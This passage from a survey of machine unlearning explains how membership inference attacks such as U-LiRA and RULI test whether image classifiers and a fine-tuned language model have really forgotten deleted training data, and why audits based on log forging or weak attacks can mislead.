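Removing all 5,000 outliers had raised the attack's advantage on the first group to 80 points, so 25 well-chosen images account for more than half of the increase. This explains why the CIFAR-100 pictures had no effect, because they were too unlike the targets to hide them from the attack. The effect is weaker for ordinary images, but the advantage on one initially safe image reached 22 points. The averages are rough because each group has only ten images.

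### What this means for deletion requests

If unlearning counts as successful whenever a membership inference attack fails to detect an example, an example hidden by similar ones passes before anyone tries to remove it. A company might use such a result to decide that a deletion request needs no action. If other people then withdraw similar examples and the company retrains the model without them, the same attack may detect the example the company kept.

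The experiments support this conclusion only for examples that stayed in the training data. If the company had removed the example and retrained from scratch, later deletions could not have made a new model memorise it. Carlini and colleagues did not test whether later deletions can uncover traces left by an approximate method. Their results are a strong reason not to use an attack to decide whether a deletion request needs action, but a weaker reason to distrust the attack after a real removal. The results also show why evaluators need the attack's score from before unlearning. If the advantage was only 2 points then, evaluators can learn almost nothing about the method from a later score of zero.

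Carlini and colleagues point out that someone could choose deletions to expose another person, but deletions can also reveal information unintentionally. *Forget Unlearning* shows that when people delete their data in response to published models, the records become interdependent, and even retraining does not guarantee a deleted record's privacy. For instance, if one person's record leads others to withdraw theirs, the absence of those other records from the new training data still reflects the first person's record.

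Later results on how deletions affect the remaining data are mixed. *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) reports higher attack accuracy on the retain set after unlearning, in tests with five algorithms. *Auditable Machine Unlearning for Privacy-Compliant Ransomware Detection* (2026) uses a method that retrains only the affected shards, and found almost no change after up to ten rounds of deletion. The second result is an average, which could hide a large change for a few individuals.

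The problem also matters for legal tests of anonymity. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (2026), which discusses European guidelines on anonymisation, warns that a test result that looks safe can stop being valid when the data changes. It also describes a possible remedy, which gives the most exposed records less weight and adds noise to every training step. On one benchmark, this lowered the risk for those records and for the rest, with no visible shift of risk between them, although the developers did not examine this in detail.

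### When different data give the same model

If similar examples can replace one another in training, it may not be possible to tell from the finished model which of them it learned from. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that this undermines any definition of unlearning based on the model's parameters.

A model whose only parameter is the average of its training numbers shows the problem. If those numbers are 2, 4 and 6, the parameter is 4. Deleting the 4 and retraining on 2 and 6 gives 4 again, so the original model is already identical to the retrained one. Deleting the 6 and retraining on 2 and 4 gives 3. But training on 3 and 5 would also have given 4, so the original model could have come from data without a 6.

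Under some definitions, a model is unlearned if training without the deleted data could have produced its parameters. By that standard, the original model has unlearned the 6, even though the 6 was in its training data. Thudi and colleagues conclude that such definitions contradict themselves, because the same model is both unlearned and not unlearned.

The argument carries over to neural networks because of how they train. At each step, the training program takes a batch of b examples, works out the update that each would cause, and applies the average. Two batches with the same average update change the weights in the same way. For a randomly drawn batch, the probability that the average lies more than ε from its expected value is at most

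σ² / (bε²),

where σ² is the total variance of a single example's update. With σ² = 1 and ε = 0.1, the limit is 10% for batches of 1,000 and 1% for batches of 10,000. Large batches therefore tend to produce similar updates whatever examples they contain.

Thudi and colleagues prove that, for any tolerance above zero, some datasets can be replaced by entirely different ones without a detectable change at any training step. The proof assumes that the trainer can choose the batch size and draw unlimited new data. In experiments with a small network on MNIST, they found substitute batches whose updates differed from the originals' by about 10⁻⁶ when batches were large.

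A log of the training steps can't show whether a model was trained on the deleted example, since the same log might also fit data without it. Thudi and colleagues conclude that unlearning is well defined only as a property of the procedure, and that an outsider must be able to check that the model's owner followed it. Certified unlearning needs the same check, because its proof covers an algorithm but cannot show that a company ran it.

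### Exact and near matches

The replies depend on how closely two updates must agree. *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023), by Teodora Baluta and colleagues, requires exact equality and gives conditions under which no other set of examples considered could have produced a given training step. Every step they sampled met these conditions, including steps that the earlier method had classed as replaceable. They trace the disagreement to unstated differences in definition, and show that small errors grow during training until the final models clearly differ. Baluta has suggested that courts could use such a test in disputes over whether a company trained on copyrighted work.

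In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) consider exact equality too strict for most audits. Repeating an honest training step can give a slightly different result, because graphics processors may add numbers in a different order and round them differently. They compared the errors of substitute batches with this noise. Replacing every example in a batch produced an error at least 10,000 times the noise in the two more precise number formats tested, and about 100 times the noise in the least precise. Replacing only one example produced errors ranging from close to the noise to nearly 100,000 times as large.

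An auditor who knows the normal level of noise could detect most near matches, but setting an error limit is difficult. In one test, repeating a step on the same type of processor gave errors of about 10⁻⁸, while a different processor gave errors of up to 10⁻⁶. A limit near 10⁻⁸ would reject honest owners who had used other hardware, and a higher limit makes deception easier.

Suliman and colleagues also proved that, in fully connected networks, two different single examples with ordinary class labels can never give exactly the same update. Different batches of more than one example can give the same update, and under some conditions a batch has infinitely many such substitutes. These may contain impossible values, such as pixels outside the permitted range. Finding a valid substitute may be computationally infeasible, though this is a conjecture.

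*The Measure of Deception* (Dixit, Hui and Saab, 2025) finds that, under certain assumptions, the share of all possible examples that are near matches shrinks roughly as ε^((d−r)/2), where d is the number of values in an example and r is the number of directions in which changing it barely affects the update. With ε = 0.01 and d − r = 10, this share is 10⁻¹⁰, ignoring constant factors. A random example would almost never match, so a dishonest owner would need unusual data, which statistical tests might detect.

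However, real datasets contain near-copies, such as the 5,275 removed from CIFAR-10, and a near-copy is not unusual data. *zkUnlearner* (2025) follows Thudi and colleagues' proposal to verify the procedure, using cryptographic proofs and batches whose random selection anyone can check. These prevent an owner from choosing convenient batches but cannot rule out a substitute example that happens to give the same update, so the system also flags suspiciously similar examples.

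### How far the argument reaches

*Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri, 2023) applies the argument to membership inference. If an attacker correctly claims that a model trained on someone's picture, the owner can reply with a training log that omits the picture and leads to almost the same model. Kong and colleagues could produce such logs for at least 98.8% of MNIST examples and 87.8% of CIFAR-10 examples. They counted a log as valid if the resulting weights stayed close to the original model's and the attacks gave the same results. The logs therefore reproduce the model only approximately, and Suliman and colleagues' stricter audit might detect them.

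The owner's defence fails for outliers, because no other example has a similar effect on the model. Kong and colleagues prove this for a simple classifier whose updates point in the direction of the training example. If the other examples are (1, 0), (2, 0) and (3, 0), none of them can produce the upward part of the update from (1, 2). Outliers are also the examples that attacks detect most reliably.

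Even a valid log proves only that the model *could* have arisen without the example, whereas membership inference estimates whether it is more likely to have arisen with or without it. If a certain level of confidence appears in 60% of models trained on an example and 2% of those trained without it, observing it multiplies the odds of membership by 30. Some other dataset might give the same model, but that hardly changes the result unless there is reason to think the owner used that dataset.

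Researchers comparing unlearning methods are in an even better position, because they know which data they used and can train many models. They can therefore test whether a method's results follow the same distribution as retraining. Kong and colleagues state that their findings don't apply to an owner's internal audits. Thudi and colleagues do argue that even whole distributions could be made to match, but this requires manipulating how batches are chosen. The usual definition of exact unlearning compares a method with ordinary retraining, which picks batches at random.

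The argument therefore rules out proving, from one model alone, that its owner did or did not use an example, but it does not rule out statistical tests of a known procedure. If a company publishes a model on which an attack fails, that does not prove the company deleted someone's data. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025), a survey of verification methods, still treats the problem as unsolved.

### Three methods on four datasets

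A known procedure can also get different verdicts on different data. In *Evaluating the Defense Potential of Machine Unlearning against Membership Inference Attacks*, Sidiropoulos, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2025) tested three methods on two image datasets, CIFAR-10 and MuFac (faces labelled by age group), and two tables of records, Purchase-100 (shopping) and Texas-100 (hospital discharges).

The methods were NegGrad, which uses gradient ascent on the forget set; SCRUB, which Jeon and colleagues also tested; and SFTC, which continues training on the retain set while confusing the model about the forget set. The attack used five shadow models, and the table shows the attack's accuracy on forgotten examples as unlearning proceeded.

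| | CIFAR-10 | MuFac | Purchase-100 | Texas-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NegGrad | Falls, but the model loses accuracy | Falls sharply; the model stays stable | Falls from 58% to 48%, but the model loses accuracy | Falls to about 50% as the model collapses |
| SCRUB | Falls slightly | Stays around 62–64% | Falls, but the model loses some accuracy | Falls steadily; the model stays stable |
| SFTC | Falls steadily; the model stays stable | Stays around 60–65% | Falls; the model stays stable | Falls steadily; the model stays stable |

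SCRUB looks successful on the hospital records and unsuccessful on the faces, while NegGrad does the reverse. NegGrad reached 50% on Texas-100 only because it destroyed the model, reducing accuracy to zero on both training and test data. Amnesiac Unlearning had also destroyed the model in Becker and Liebig's experiment.

After SFTC was applied on Purchase-100, the attack became less accurate, yet the model classified the forgotten records almost as well as before. Sidiropoulos and colleagues take this to mean that a model can resist attacks even when unlearning is incomplete. One possible reason is that confusing the model lowers its confidence without changing its answer. A record classified correctly with a confidence of 0.70 looks less like a training example than one classified correctly with a confidence of 0.99.

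Since a retrained model may also classify forgotten examples correctly, it is better to compare accuracy on the forget set with accuracy on unseen data. On MuFac, a model unlearned with SFTC was about 85% accurate on the forget set and 30% on the test set. If the forget set was a random sample, a retrained model should do about equally well on both, so this gap is strong evidence that the unlearned model still remembered the faces.

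The data may not explain all the variation, because the network, learning rate and length of training also differed between datasets. Sidiropoulos and colleagues found that the learning rate alone can affect the attack's accuracy on forgotten data, which fell faster at higher rates while the model still classified 97 to 100% of that data correctly.

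## A stronger attack on methods that had passed, 2024

By 2024, several unlearning methods had reduced the success of the usual membership inference attacks almost to chance. Hayes and colleagues suspected that this was partly because the attacks were weak. Nearly all were population attacks, which apply the same decision rule to every example. When they tested the same methods with a per-example attack, they found far more leakage.

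### Why a single rule misses so much

A model can be confident about an image because it trained on that image or because the image is easy to classify, and a population attack cannot distinguish the two cases. For *Deep Unlearn*, a benchmark of 18 unlearning methods, Cadet, Borovykh and colleagues (2024) ran a population attack on ten CIFAR-100 models retrained without the forget set. In all ten, the attack labelled the same 10% of the forget set as forgotten examples, although none of the models had trained on them. Random guessing would label only about 0.1% of the images this way in all ten models. The attack's labels evidently depended heavily on the images themselves.

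Unlearning adds to the problem because it does not affect all examples equally. In an invented case, a model that has unlearned two photographs of dogs gives each a confidence of 0.88 in the correct label. Photograph A is unusual, and models that never saw it give it only 0.50. Photograph B is easy, and models that never saw it give it 0.98. The unlearned model is therefore too confident about A and not confident enough about B. No single confidence threshold can distinguish the unlearned model from models that never saw the photograph in both cases, but a different rule for each photograph can.

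### How U-LiRA works

LiRA, the attack that revealed the onion effect, compares a model with shadow models that did and did not train on the example. After unlearning, that is the wrong comparison, because a forgotten example may no longer resemble an ordinary member. *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning* (2023) proposed the first adaptation to unlearning. The version by Hayes and colleagues, called U-LiRA, has five steps:

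1. The evaluator trains shadow models on data that includes the example, then applies the unlearning method to make them forget it.
2. The evaluator prepares a second group of shadow models that never trained on the example.
3. For each shadow model, the evaluator converts the confidence p in the correct label to ln(p/(1 − p)). Raw confidences bunch together just below 1, and this scaling spreads them out.
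4. The evaluator fits a Gaussian, or bell curve, to the scaled values of each group.
5. The evaluator reads off the height of both curves at the target model's scaled confidence. If the heights are a for the "forgotten" curve and b for the "never seen" curve, the estimated probability that the model forgot the example is a/(a + b). Above one half, the attack answers "forgotten".

For the two photographs, a confidence of 0.88 becomes about 2, 0.50 becomes 0, and 0.98 becomes about 4. Suppose every curve has a standard deviation of 1 and the target model gives both photographs a confidence of 0.97, which becomes 3.48.

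| | Centre of "forgotten" curve | Centre of "never seen" curve | Heights at 3.48 | Probability of "forgotten" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph A | 2 | 0 | 0.134 and 0.001 | 99% |
| Photograph B | 2 | 4 | 0.134 and 0.348 | 28% |

The attack answers "forgotten" for A and "never seen" for B, though the model is equally confident about both.

The attack is based on the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which states that, for any permitted rate of false positives, a test that compares the two likelihoods catches the most true cases. The optimal test would use the likelihoods of the whole model, which nobody can compute for a deep network. LiRA and U-LiRA instead use the model's confidence on one example and approximate the true distributions with Gaussians, which makes the attack strong but not optimal.

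### The test on CIFAR-10

Hayes and colleagues tested seven methods, including two with the best recent results. One was SCRUB, which moves the model away from its original outputs on the forget set but not on the retain set. Its developers also proposed a stopping rule that picks the version whose error on the forget set is closest to its error on similar unseen examples. Two of SCRUB's developers, Jamie Hayes and Eleni Triantafillou, were also on the team that attacked it.

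The other was the sparsity method of Jia and colleagues, who had found that approximate unlearning generally works better in sparse networks. The method continues training on the retain set, with a penalty on the sum of the absolute values of the weights. This penalty drives many weights towards zero.

The experiment reused its models heavily:

- They trained 256 networks of a standard type, ResNet-18, each on a random half of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. Every image was therefore in the training data of about 128 networks.
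- They applied each unlearning method to every network 40 times, with a different forget set each time. Each forget set contained 200 random images from one class, dogs. This gave 10,240 unlearned models per method.
- They used half of the unlearned models as shadow models and attacked the other half. For each of the 5,000 dog images, they found 128 shadow models that had forgotten it and 128 that had never trained on it.

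The shadow models that had never been trained on a given image had also gone through unlearning, but of other images, so the attack could not succeed just by detecting that unlearning had taken place.

For comparison, Hayes and colleagues ran the strongest population attack they had tried, which trains directly on some of the target model's outputs for forgotten and unseen images. This gave it an advantage over U-LiRA, which learns only from shadow models.

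Before unlearning, both attacks were more than 78% accurate. Against SCRUB and the sparsity method, the population attack's accuracy fell below 55%, which would usually count as successful unlearning. U-LiRA's margin over chance (50%) was two to three times as large. If the population attack scored 54%, for example, U-LiRA would score 58% to 62%. Both methods had reduced the leakage, but by much less than the usual population attack suggested.

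SCRUB's stopping rule helps explain the difference. It compares the average error on forgotten images with the average on unseen ones, and these averages can match even if the error on every forgotten image is too high or too low. A population attack is likely to miss these deviations, which U-LiRA tests for one image at a time.

The models were easier to attack than most models in use would be. They were trained on only half the training data, and without the usual data augmentation (slightly altered copies of the images), to keep the results comparable with earlier unlearning studies. Their test accuracy was 73%, far below what the same network can reach.

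### Unequal protection

Unlearning can also leave some people worse off, and an average can hide this. Hayes and colleagues calculated U-LiRA's estimated membership probability for each dog image before and after unlearning, averaged over 100 models whose forget set included it. SCRUB and the sparsity method lowered this probability for the most images, but every method raised it for a few, making those images easier to identify than before.

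An attack's result also depends on chance. In one experiment, 100 target models had forgotten the same image and differed only in the order of their training batches. On average, U-LiRA gave a probability above 90% that the image had been forgotten, but for ten of the models it wrongly classified the image as never seen. A single attack on a single model is therefore weak evidence about any one person's data.

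Unlearning also reduced the privacy of people who had not asked for their data to be deleted. After SCRUB and the sparsity method, more than half of the retained images were easier to identify as training data. After NegGrad+, which combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set, nearly 70% were. The onion effect, in which removing some examples exposes others, may explain part of this. But Hayes and colleagues point to a more direct cause, continued training on the retain set, which increases overfitting. They suggest adding noise to this extra training through differential privacy, which limits the influence of any one example.

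Retraining from scratch may not avoid the problem. *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* reports that a population attack labelled 80.27% of the retained CIFAR-10 images "member" before unlearning and 90.87% after full retraining. These figures cover only retained images, so the real increase in exposure would be smaller if the attack also labelled more unseen images "member" after retraining.

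### A language model and over-unlearning

The second experiment used PaLM 2, a Google language model. Hayes and colleagues fine-tuned it on 1,000 ordinary prompts and answers, plus 300 they had written for the experiment: 100 random strings, 100 invented pieces of private information, such as a named person's salary, and 100 false answers, for example about what the moon is made of. The model memorised all 300 and could complete them from the prompt. The researchers then tried to remove one group of 100 at a time, either by gradient ascent on that group or by further training on the rest.

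U-LiRA's accuracy never fell below 80% for the private information or the false answers. The population attack was much less accurate, and anyone relying on it alone could again have concluded that unlearning had worked. Both unlearning methods were simple baselines. SCRUB was left out because it was designed for classifiers, and adapting it might have made the test unfair. The result also comes from a small, memorised fine-tuning set, and attacks on language models' pretraining data are much weaker.

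On the random strings, U-LiRA's accuracy rose again when unlearning went too far. With further training on the other data, accuracy dropped sharply after two passes through the data, started rising at the third, and by the tenth was back at its level before unlearning.

Suppose models that never saw a particular string have an average loss of 6.0 on it, with a standard deviation of 0.2. A model that memorised the string has a loss of 0.1, which reveals that it was trained on it. After two passes of unlearning, the loss is 5.9, within the normal range for models that never saw the string. After ten passes, it is 9.0, which is 15 standard deviations above the average, so the string stands out again. This problem is called over-unlearning. With an attack that treats only low loss as a sign of membership, the model would look safest after ten passes, although it was far safer after two.

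It is hard to stop at the right moment for every example. Hayes and colleagues tried gradient ascent, excluding each string from further updates once its loss passed the average for models not trained on it. The losses of many excluded strings kept rising anyway, because unlearning the other strings still affected them. When the procedure ended, U-LiRA was still more than 75% accurate.

This experiment has a weakness that the CIFAR-10 test did not have. The comparison models had trained only on the 1,000 ordinary examples, and had neither seen the other 200 special examples nor gone through unlearning. U-LiRA could therefore succeed partly by detecting these differences. Hayes and colleagues suspect that gradient ascent taught the model to give *any* random string a high loss. If so, an attacker could tell from a high loss that the company had unlearned some random strings, but not which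 ones. The experiment clearly shows that the unlearned models differed from models that had never seen the data, but it is less clear how much an attacker could learn about a particular string.

### When a cheap attack is good enough

On CIFAR-10, the seven methods ranked in a similar order, from most to least leakage, under the population attack and U-LiRA. Hayes and colleagues conclude that an attack that needs less compute, such as the population attack, may be enough to tell which of two methods is better, even though it underestimates how much both leak.

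A membership inference attack can rank unlearning methods correctly if it misses a similar share of the leakage for each one. A low score still cannot prove that a method leaks little, because any attack's success is only a lower limit on what the best attack could achieve.

A population attack can rank methods in the wrong order when they leak in different ways. Suppose one method leaves the model slightly too confident on every forgotten example. A population attack is then 56% accurate and a per-example attack 58%. Another method leaves the model too confident on half of the examples and not confident enough on the other half. These errors cancel out in the population attack, which is 50% accurate, but the per-example attack is 70% accurate. The population attack would therefore rank the second method higher, although it leaks more. This is most likely when developers have tuned a method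 to match averages or to beat the population attack. Jeon and colleagues' sham method, which changed only the last layer, also did well against a population attack.

An attack that takes little compute also can't rank methods that all score about the same. When Cadet and colleagues tested ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, their population attack was only 55% accurate before any unlearning. Of the 15 methods that produced usable models, 13 scored between 48% and 52%, so the attack could distinguish the two worst methods but could hardly separate the others. Cadet and colleagues sensibly used it as a first filter, then ran U-LiRA on the best performers.

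Filtering is meant to reduce computation. *Attribute-to-Delete* (2024) points out that U-LiRA as first described would be infeasible in most cases, because it trains new models for every example. For 5,000 images with 128 models of each kind, that would take 1.28 million training runs. Hayes and colleagues used each model to test many images, so they needed only 256 training runs and 10,240 unlearning runs per method, with each unlearning run taking much less computation than a training run. That is practical for research on small networks, but not as a routine check after each deletion request.

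### Where U-LiRA itself can fail

U-LiRA assumes that the scaled confidences follow a bell curve, and unlearning can break this assumption. Suppose a method leaves half of its models with a scaled confidence near −1 on an example and the other half near +1, while the values for models never trained on that example follow a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The two sets of values have the same average and nearly the same spread, so U-LiRA fits almost the same curve to both and can do little better than chance, even though a plot would clearly show the difference.

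Hayes and colleagues built an artificial case like this, in which U-LiRA was about 58% accurate. An attack that estimated the shape of each distribution from the data, without assuming a bell curve, reached nearly 80%. For one real CIFAR-10 image, switching to this attack raised accuracy from 50.1% to 55.6%. They add that anyone could give a model's outputs a two-peaked shape without retraining it. A developer could therefore get a low U-LiRA score without removing anything, so a low score does not prove unlearning either.

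Hayes and colleagues also concede that their assumptions about the attacker may be unrealistic in most settings, but argue that privacy should hold in the worst case. Papers on approximate unlearning rarely define a threat model, a statement of what the attacker knows and can do, so Hayes and colleagues adopted the assumptions of LiRA, whose attacker knows the training procedure and has access to similar data. They ask future papers to state which attackers a method is meant to stop.

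### Is the strong attacker realistic?

Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks*, argue that such attacks greatly exaggerate the danger to real people. They set five conditions that an attack must meet to be a genuine threat:

- The training data must make it possible to learn something sensitive and certain about a person.
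- The model must not be overfitted. They allow a gap of up to 10 percentage points between training and test accuracy.
- The model must be good enough for someone to use, with a test accuracy within 5% of the best published result.
- At least 95% of the people the attack identifies as members must really be members, when only 10% of all candidates are.
- The attack must be affordable.

They reviewed 13 well-known attacks, none designed for unlearning, in 61 combinations of attack and dataset. No attack met all of the last four conditions. Of the 37 combinations with enough information to judge overfitting, 27 used overfitted models. LiRA was reliable on four of its five datasets, but needed 32 to 256 shadow models.

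The condition about reliability matters most for interpreting U-LiRA's scores. Most studies test equal numbers of members and non-members, but a real attacker may face far more non-members. If a share π of the candidates are members, the share of the attack's accusations that are correct is

π · TPR / (π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR),

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. In one test, LiRA had a true positive rate of 4.1% and a false positive rate of 0.1%. With equal numbers, about 98% of its accusations would be correct, but with 10% members only 82% would be. For a less selective attack the drop is much greater. An attack that is right about 62% of members and 62% of non-members would make correct accusations only about 15% of the time. By this standard, U-LiRA's average success against SCRUB would not tell an attacker much about most people, although some individuals were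 far more exposed than the average.

Some of the conditions seem too strict. The sensitive-information condition requires the training data to cover an entire population, since otherwise the person could claim that the record belongs to someone similar. But if an attacker holds a patient's full medical record and finds that a clinic's model trained on it, few other people could plausibly match that record. Jebreel and colleagues accept that membership in such a dataset can violate privacy. The accuracy condition also excludes a CIFAR-10 model that is 92.4% accurate, because the best published model reaches 99.5%. Many organisations use models that fall further short of the best available.

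*Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* finds that LiRA loses much of its apparent advantage when developers use standard techniques against overfitting. Its precision falls further when a realistic share of the tested examples are members. But its scores still rank examples meaningfully by risk, so the paper recommends it for auditing rather than for identifying a few people from a single run.

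Stating the purpose of the test resolves much of the dispute. *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* distinguishes attacks that evaluate an unlearning method from attacks that show a practical threat, and only the first kind may assume a very well-informed attacker. *WARP* (2025) notes that U-LiRA's shadow models use the same unlearning method and settings as the model under test. A stranger would seldom know these, but the developer of the method always does. It makes sense to use everything the developer knows when testing whether unlearning matches retraining, but not when estimating the risk to a patient whose record a hospital has deleted, for which a weaker attack may give a more realistic figure.

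### Newer methods under U-LiRA

Two methods did well in the benchmark by Cadet and colleagues, both from entries to a 2023 unlearning competition. Masked Small Gradients uses gradients on the forget and retain sets to choose which weights to reset, then trains on the retain set. Convolution Transpose scrambles the network's image filters by swapping the rows and columns of their weights, then also trains on the retain set. Cadet and colleagues trained 64 networks on CIFAR-10, removed ten different random tenths of the data from each, and concluded that both methods resist U-LiRA.

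Both methods disrupt much of the network and rebuild it from the retain set, which makes them closer to retraining than SCRUB is. On average, they took about a fifth and a tenth as long as retraining. They also reduced accuracy somewhat. In the main CIFAR-10 test, the resulting models were 83% and 81% accurate on the test set, compared with 87% for a retrained model. Cadet and colleagues also trained with data augmentation, which Hayes and colleagues had left out, so their models may have leaked less to begin with. They warn that stronger attacks may overturn their result.

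Later claims of resistance have weaker support. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* describes its methods for removing whole classes as strongly resilient because they had the lowest U-LiRA accuracy of those tested. But the lowest accuracy was 67.72%, far above the 50% that the paper calls ideal. The attack also used only three shadow models of each kind, too few to estimate a bell curve well, so an attack with more shadow models might have been more accurate.

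*Machine Unlearning in Low-Dimensional Feature Subspace* (2026) reports an AUC near 0.5 for its method, LOFT, but the attack was plain LiRA. The shadow models had trained on the forgotten classes without unlearning them, so the attack did not test for the traces that unlearning leaves. The attack's AUC on the retrained model was near zero, which would mean that a reversed attack could separate the forgotten training images from test images of the same classes almost perfectly. The retrained model had trained on neither set, so it cannot contain that information. The signal probably came from the shadow models, which had trained on one set but not the other.

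Removing individual examples may be harder than removing classes. *Learning with Unlearning* (Vahedifar, Bozorgtabar and Zhang, 2026) presents a method that resets the weights most important to the forget set. When the method removes a class, it also blocks that class from the model's outputs. It can't do this for individual examples, because the model must still be able to predict their classes, and the paper reports its weakest results on removing individual examples.

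Even the original finding depends on the setting. *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (2025) reran U-LiRA with forgotten examples from a single class, and the attack was only 50.2% accurate against the sparsity method and 53.75% against SCRUB. At a false positive rate of 1%, it identified 0.5% and 1.13% of the forgotten examples, about what guessing would achieve. A different per-example attack did only slightly better on the same examples. The paper therefore attributes the weak results to the choice of examples, since few images in a randomly chosen forget set are vulnerable enough for any attack to identify.

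## Testing the examples a model remembers best, 2025

Nima Naderloui, Shenao Yan and colleagues (2025) tested unlearning on the images that a model remembers best. *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* presents their framework, RULI (Rectified Unlearning Evaluation Framework via Likelihood Inference), and also reports the rerun of U-LiRA that found very little leakage.

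### Three criticisms of earlier tests

Naderloui and colleagues object to average-case (population) attacks because models memorise some examples far more than others. They also object to random forget sets, which mostly contain examples that were never at much risk. Finally, they object that papers usually compare an unlearned model with a retrained one by accuracy alone, since two equally accurate models can behave differently on individual examples.

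Later results support the objection about accuracy. In *Sample-Grained Approximate Unlearning with Provable Per-Sample Bounds*, Xiao, Jin and colleagues (2026) ran SalUn on CIFAR-10. The unlearned model's accuracy on the forget, retain and test sets was within two points of a retrained model's. They repeated the unlearning many times and compared the spread of outputs for each image with the spread under retraining. On a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap), the average difference was 0.90, compared with 0.06 for retraining itself.

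Grimes, Abidi and colleagues (2024), in *Gone but Not Forgotten*, had already argued that evaluators should use strong attacks and report worst-case results, because people without a guarantee of privacy care about the worst outcome for themselves. They also wanted evaluators to test repeated unlearning and to test against attackers who have the model's outputs from both before and after unlearning. In a preliminary experiment, they removed 1% of CIFAR-10's training data at a time, and one method soon reduced the model to random guessing. RULI adopts only the worst-case proposal. It assumes the attacker never sees the original model, and it tests a single round of unlearning.

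### Two questions and two ratios

RULI separately measures two things that earlier tests often merged. *Privacy leakage* is how well someone with access to the unlearned model can tell a forgotten example from one the model never saw. *Closeness to retraining*, which Naderloui and colleagues call efficacy, is how hard it is to tell the unlearned model's outputs from those of a model trained without the example.

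For each example z, the evaluator trains shadow models and records their confidence in three situations:

- The model trained on z and then unlearned it ("forgotten").
- The model never trained on z, but unlearned other examples ("held out").
- The model never trained on z and unlearned nothing ("retrained").

The evaluator estimates how likely each level of confidence is in each situation. RULI takes the shape of these distributions from the data, so it avoids U-LiRA's assumption of a bell curve. It then computes two likelihood ratios:

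Λ(z) = p(output | forgotten) / p(output | held out)

Ψ(z) = p(output | forgotten) / p(output | retrained)

A high Λ suggests that the example was forgotten, and a high Ψ suggests that the output came from an unlearned model. The output always comes from the unlearned model for Λ, whereas for Ψ it comes from the unlearned model if that model forgot z, and otherwise from a model trained without z. Only Λ corresponds to a real attack, but developers can use Ψ as a check because they can train both kinds of model.

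The answers can differ, as they do for a hypothetical method that lowers the model's scaled confidence by 2 on every photograph, whether or not the model trained on it. Before unlearning, confidence on an ordinary photograph averaged 4 with or without training on it. On an unusual photograph, training raised the average from 2 to 4. The table shows the averages after unlearning and the accuracy of the best attack, assuming every distribution is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.

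| | Forgotten | Held out | Retrained | Accuracy on privacy leakage | Accuracy on closeness to retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photograph | 2 | 2 | 4 | 50% | 84% |
| Unusual photograph | 2 | 0 | 2 | 84% | 50% |

An attacker cannot identify the ordinary photograph, even though the unlearned model differs from a retrained one on it. On the unusual photograph the two models match exactly, but an attacker can still identify it because the unlearned model is less confident about similar photographs it was never trained on. At a confidence of 2, Λ is 1 for the ordinary photograph and 7.4 for the unusual one, while Ψ is 7.4 for the ordinary photograph and 1 for the unusual one.

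This is why RULI measures leakage against held-out examples. U-LiRA, as Naderloui and colleagues describe it, compares the forgotten and retrained distributions. These are identical for the unusual photograph, so U-LiRA would miss the leak. For all 12 random CIFAR-10 images that Naderloui and colleagues checked, the held-out and retrained distributions differed clearly under each of three approximate methods. Their criticism applies to Hayes and colleagues' language-model test, but not to their CIFAR-10 test, where the comparison models had also unlearned other images.

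A high Ψ score may reflect a general side effect of unlearning rather than any trace of z, because Ψ's "retrained" models have unlearned nothing.

### Finding and mixing the vulnerable examples

To find the examples a model remembers best, Naderloui and colleagues trained 256 shadow models and ran the LiRA attack on 25,000 CIFAR-10 training images. They set the threshold to misclassify only 0.01% of non-members as members. The attack identified 627 images (about 2.5%) as members, and they classed these as vulnerable. For 16,586 others, the attack's estimate was close to chance. On CIFAR-100, 2,583 images (10.3%) were vulnerable.

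They then built several forget sets, including one of 600 random images, one of 600 vulnerable images, and one that mixed 600 vulnerable images with 600 protected ones, which the attack could not identify. In the mixed set, the vulnerable images served as canaries, examples planted to reveal leakage, and only these images counted toward the attack's score. In a similar test with random images instead of protected ones, they left 100 vulnerable images in the training data to guard against the onion effect.

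They also checked that the forgotten and held-out canaries did not differ in kind. A classifier that saw only the images, not the unlearned model, separated the two groups with just 52% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

### Leakage on images and text

The first experiment used 90 shadow models and four unlearning methods on CIFAR-10. GA+ applies gradient ascent to the forget set and then fine-tunes on the retain set. Each cell shows the attack accuracy, then the true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate.

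| Method | Random images | One class | Vulnerable images only | Vulnerable images in a mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparsity method | 48%, 1% | 54%, 0% | 51%, 1% | 53%, 1.9% |
| SCRUB | 52%, 3% | 57%, 1% | 55%, 5% | 68%, 8.5% |
| GA+ | 55%, 7% | 55%, 3% | 65%, 6% | 69%, 22.8% |
| NegGrad+ | 53%, 4% | 59%, 4% | 70%, 21% | 72%, 18.5% |

On random images, three of the four methods look nearly perfect by attack accuracy. But GA+ leaves more than a fifth of the vulnerable images in a mixture identifiable at a false positive rate of 1%, and Naderloui and colleagues report at least 20% on CIFAR-100 too. GA+ leaked much more than SCRUB, but the two were about equally far from the retrained model in accuracy on the forget set (7.75 and 7.5 points), so accuracy did not reveal the difference in leakage.

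Forgetting only vulnerable images went better than Naderloui and colleagues expected. SCRUB reduced the attack's accuracy to 55%, compared with 68% when such images were part of a mixture. They suspect batch averaging causes the difference. Memorised images need a large change and protected ones almost none, so a step based on their average does too little for the memorised images. When they tested this by sorting SCRUB's batches by how strongly the model had memorised the images, attack accuracy fell to 61% and the true positive rate to 3%, which supports the explanation. NegGrad+ is an exception, since it did about as badly with vulnerable images alone as with the mixture.

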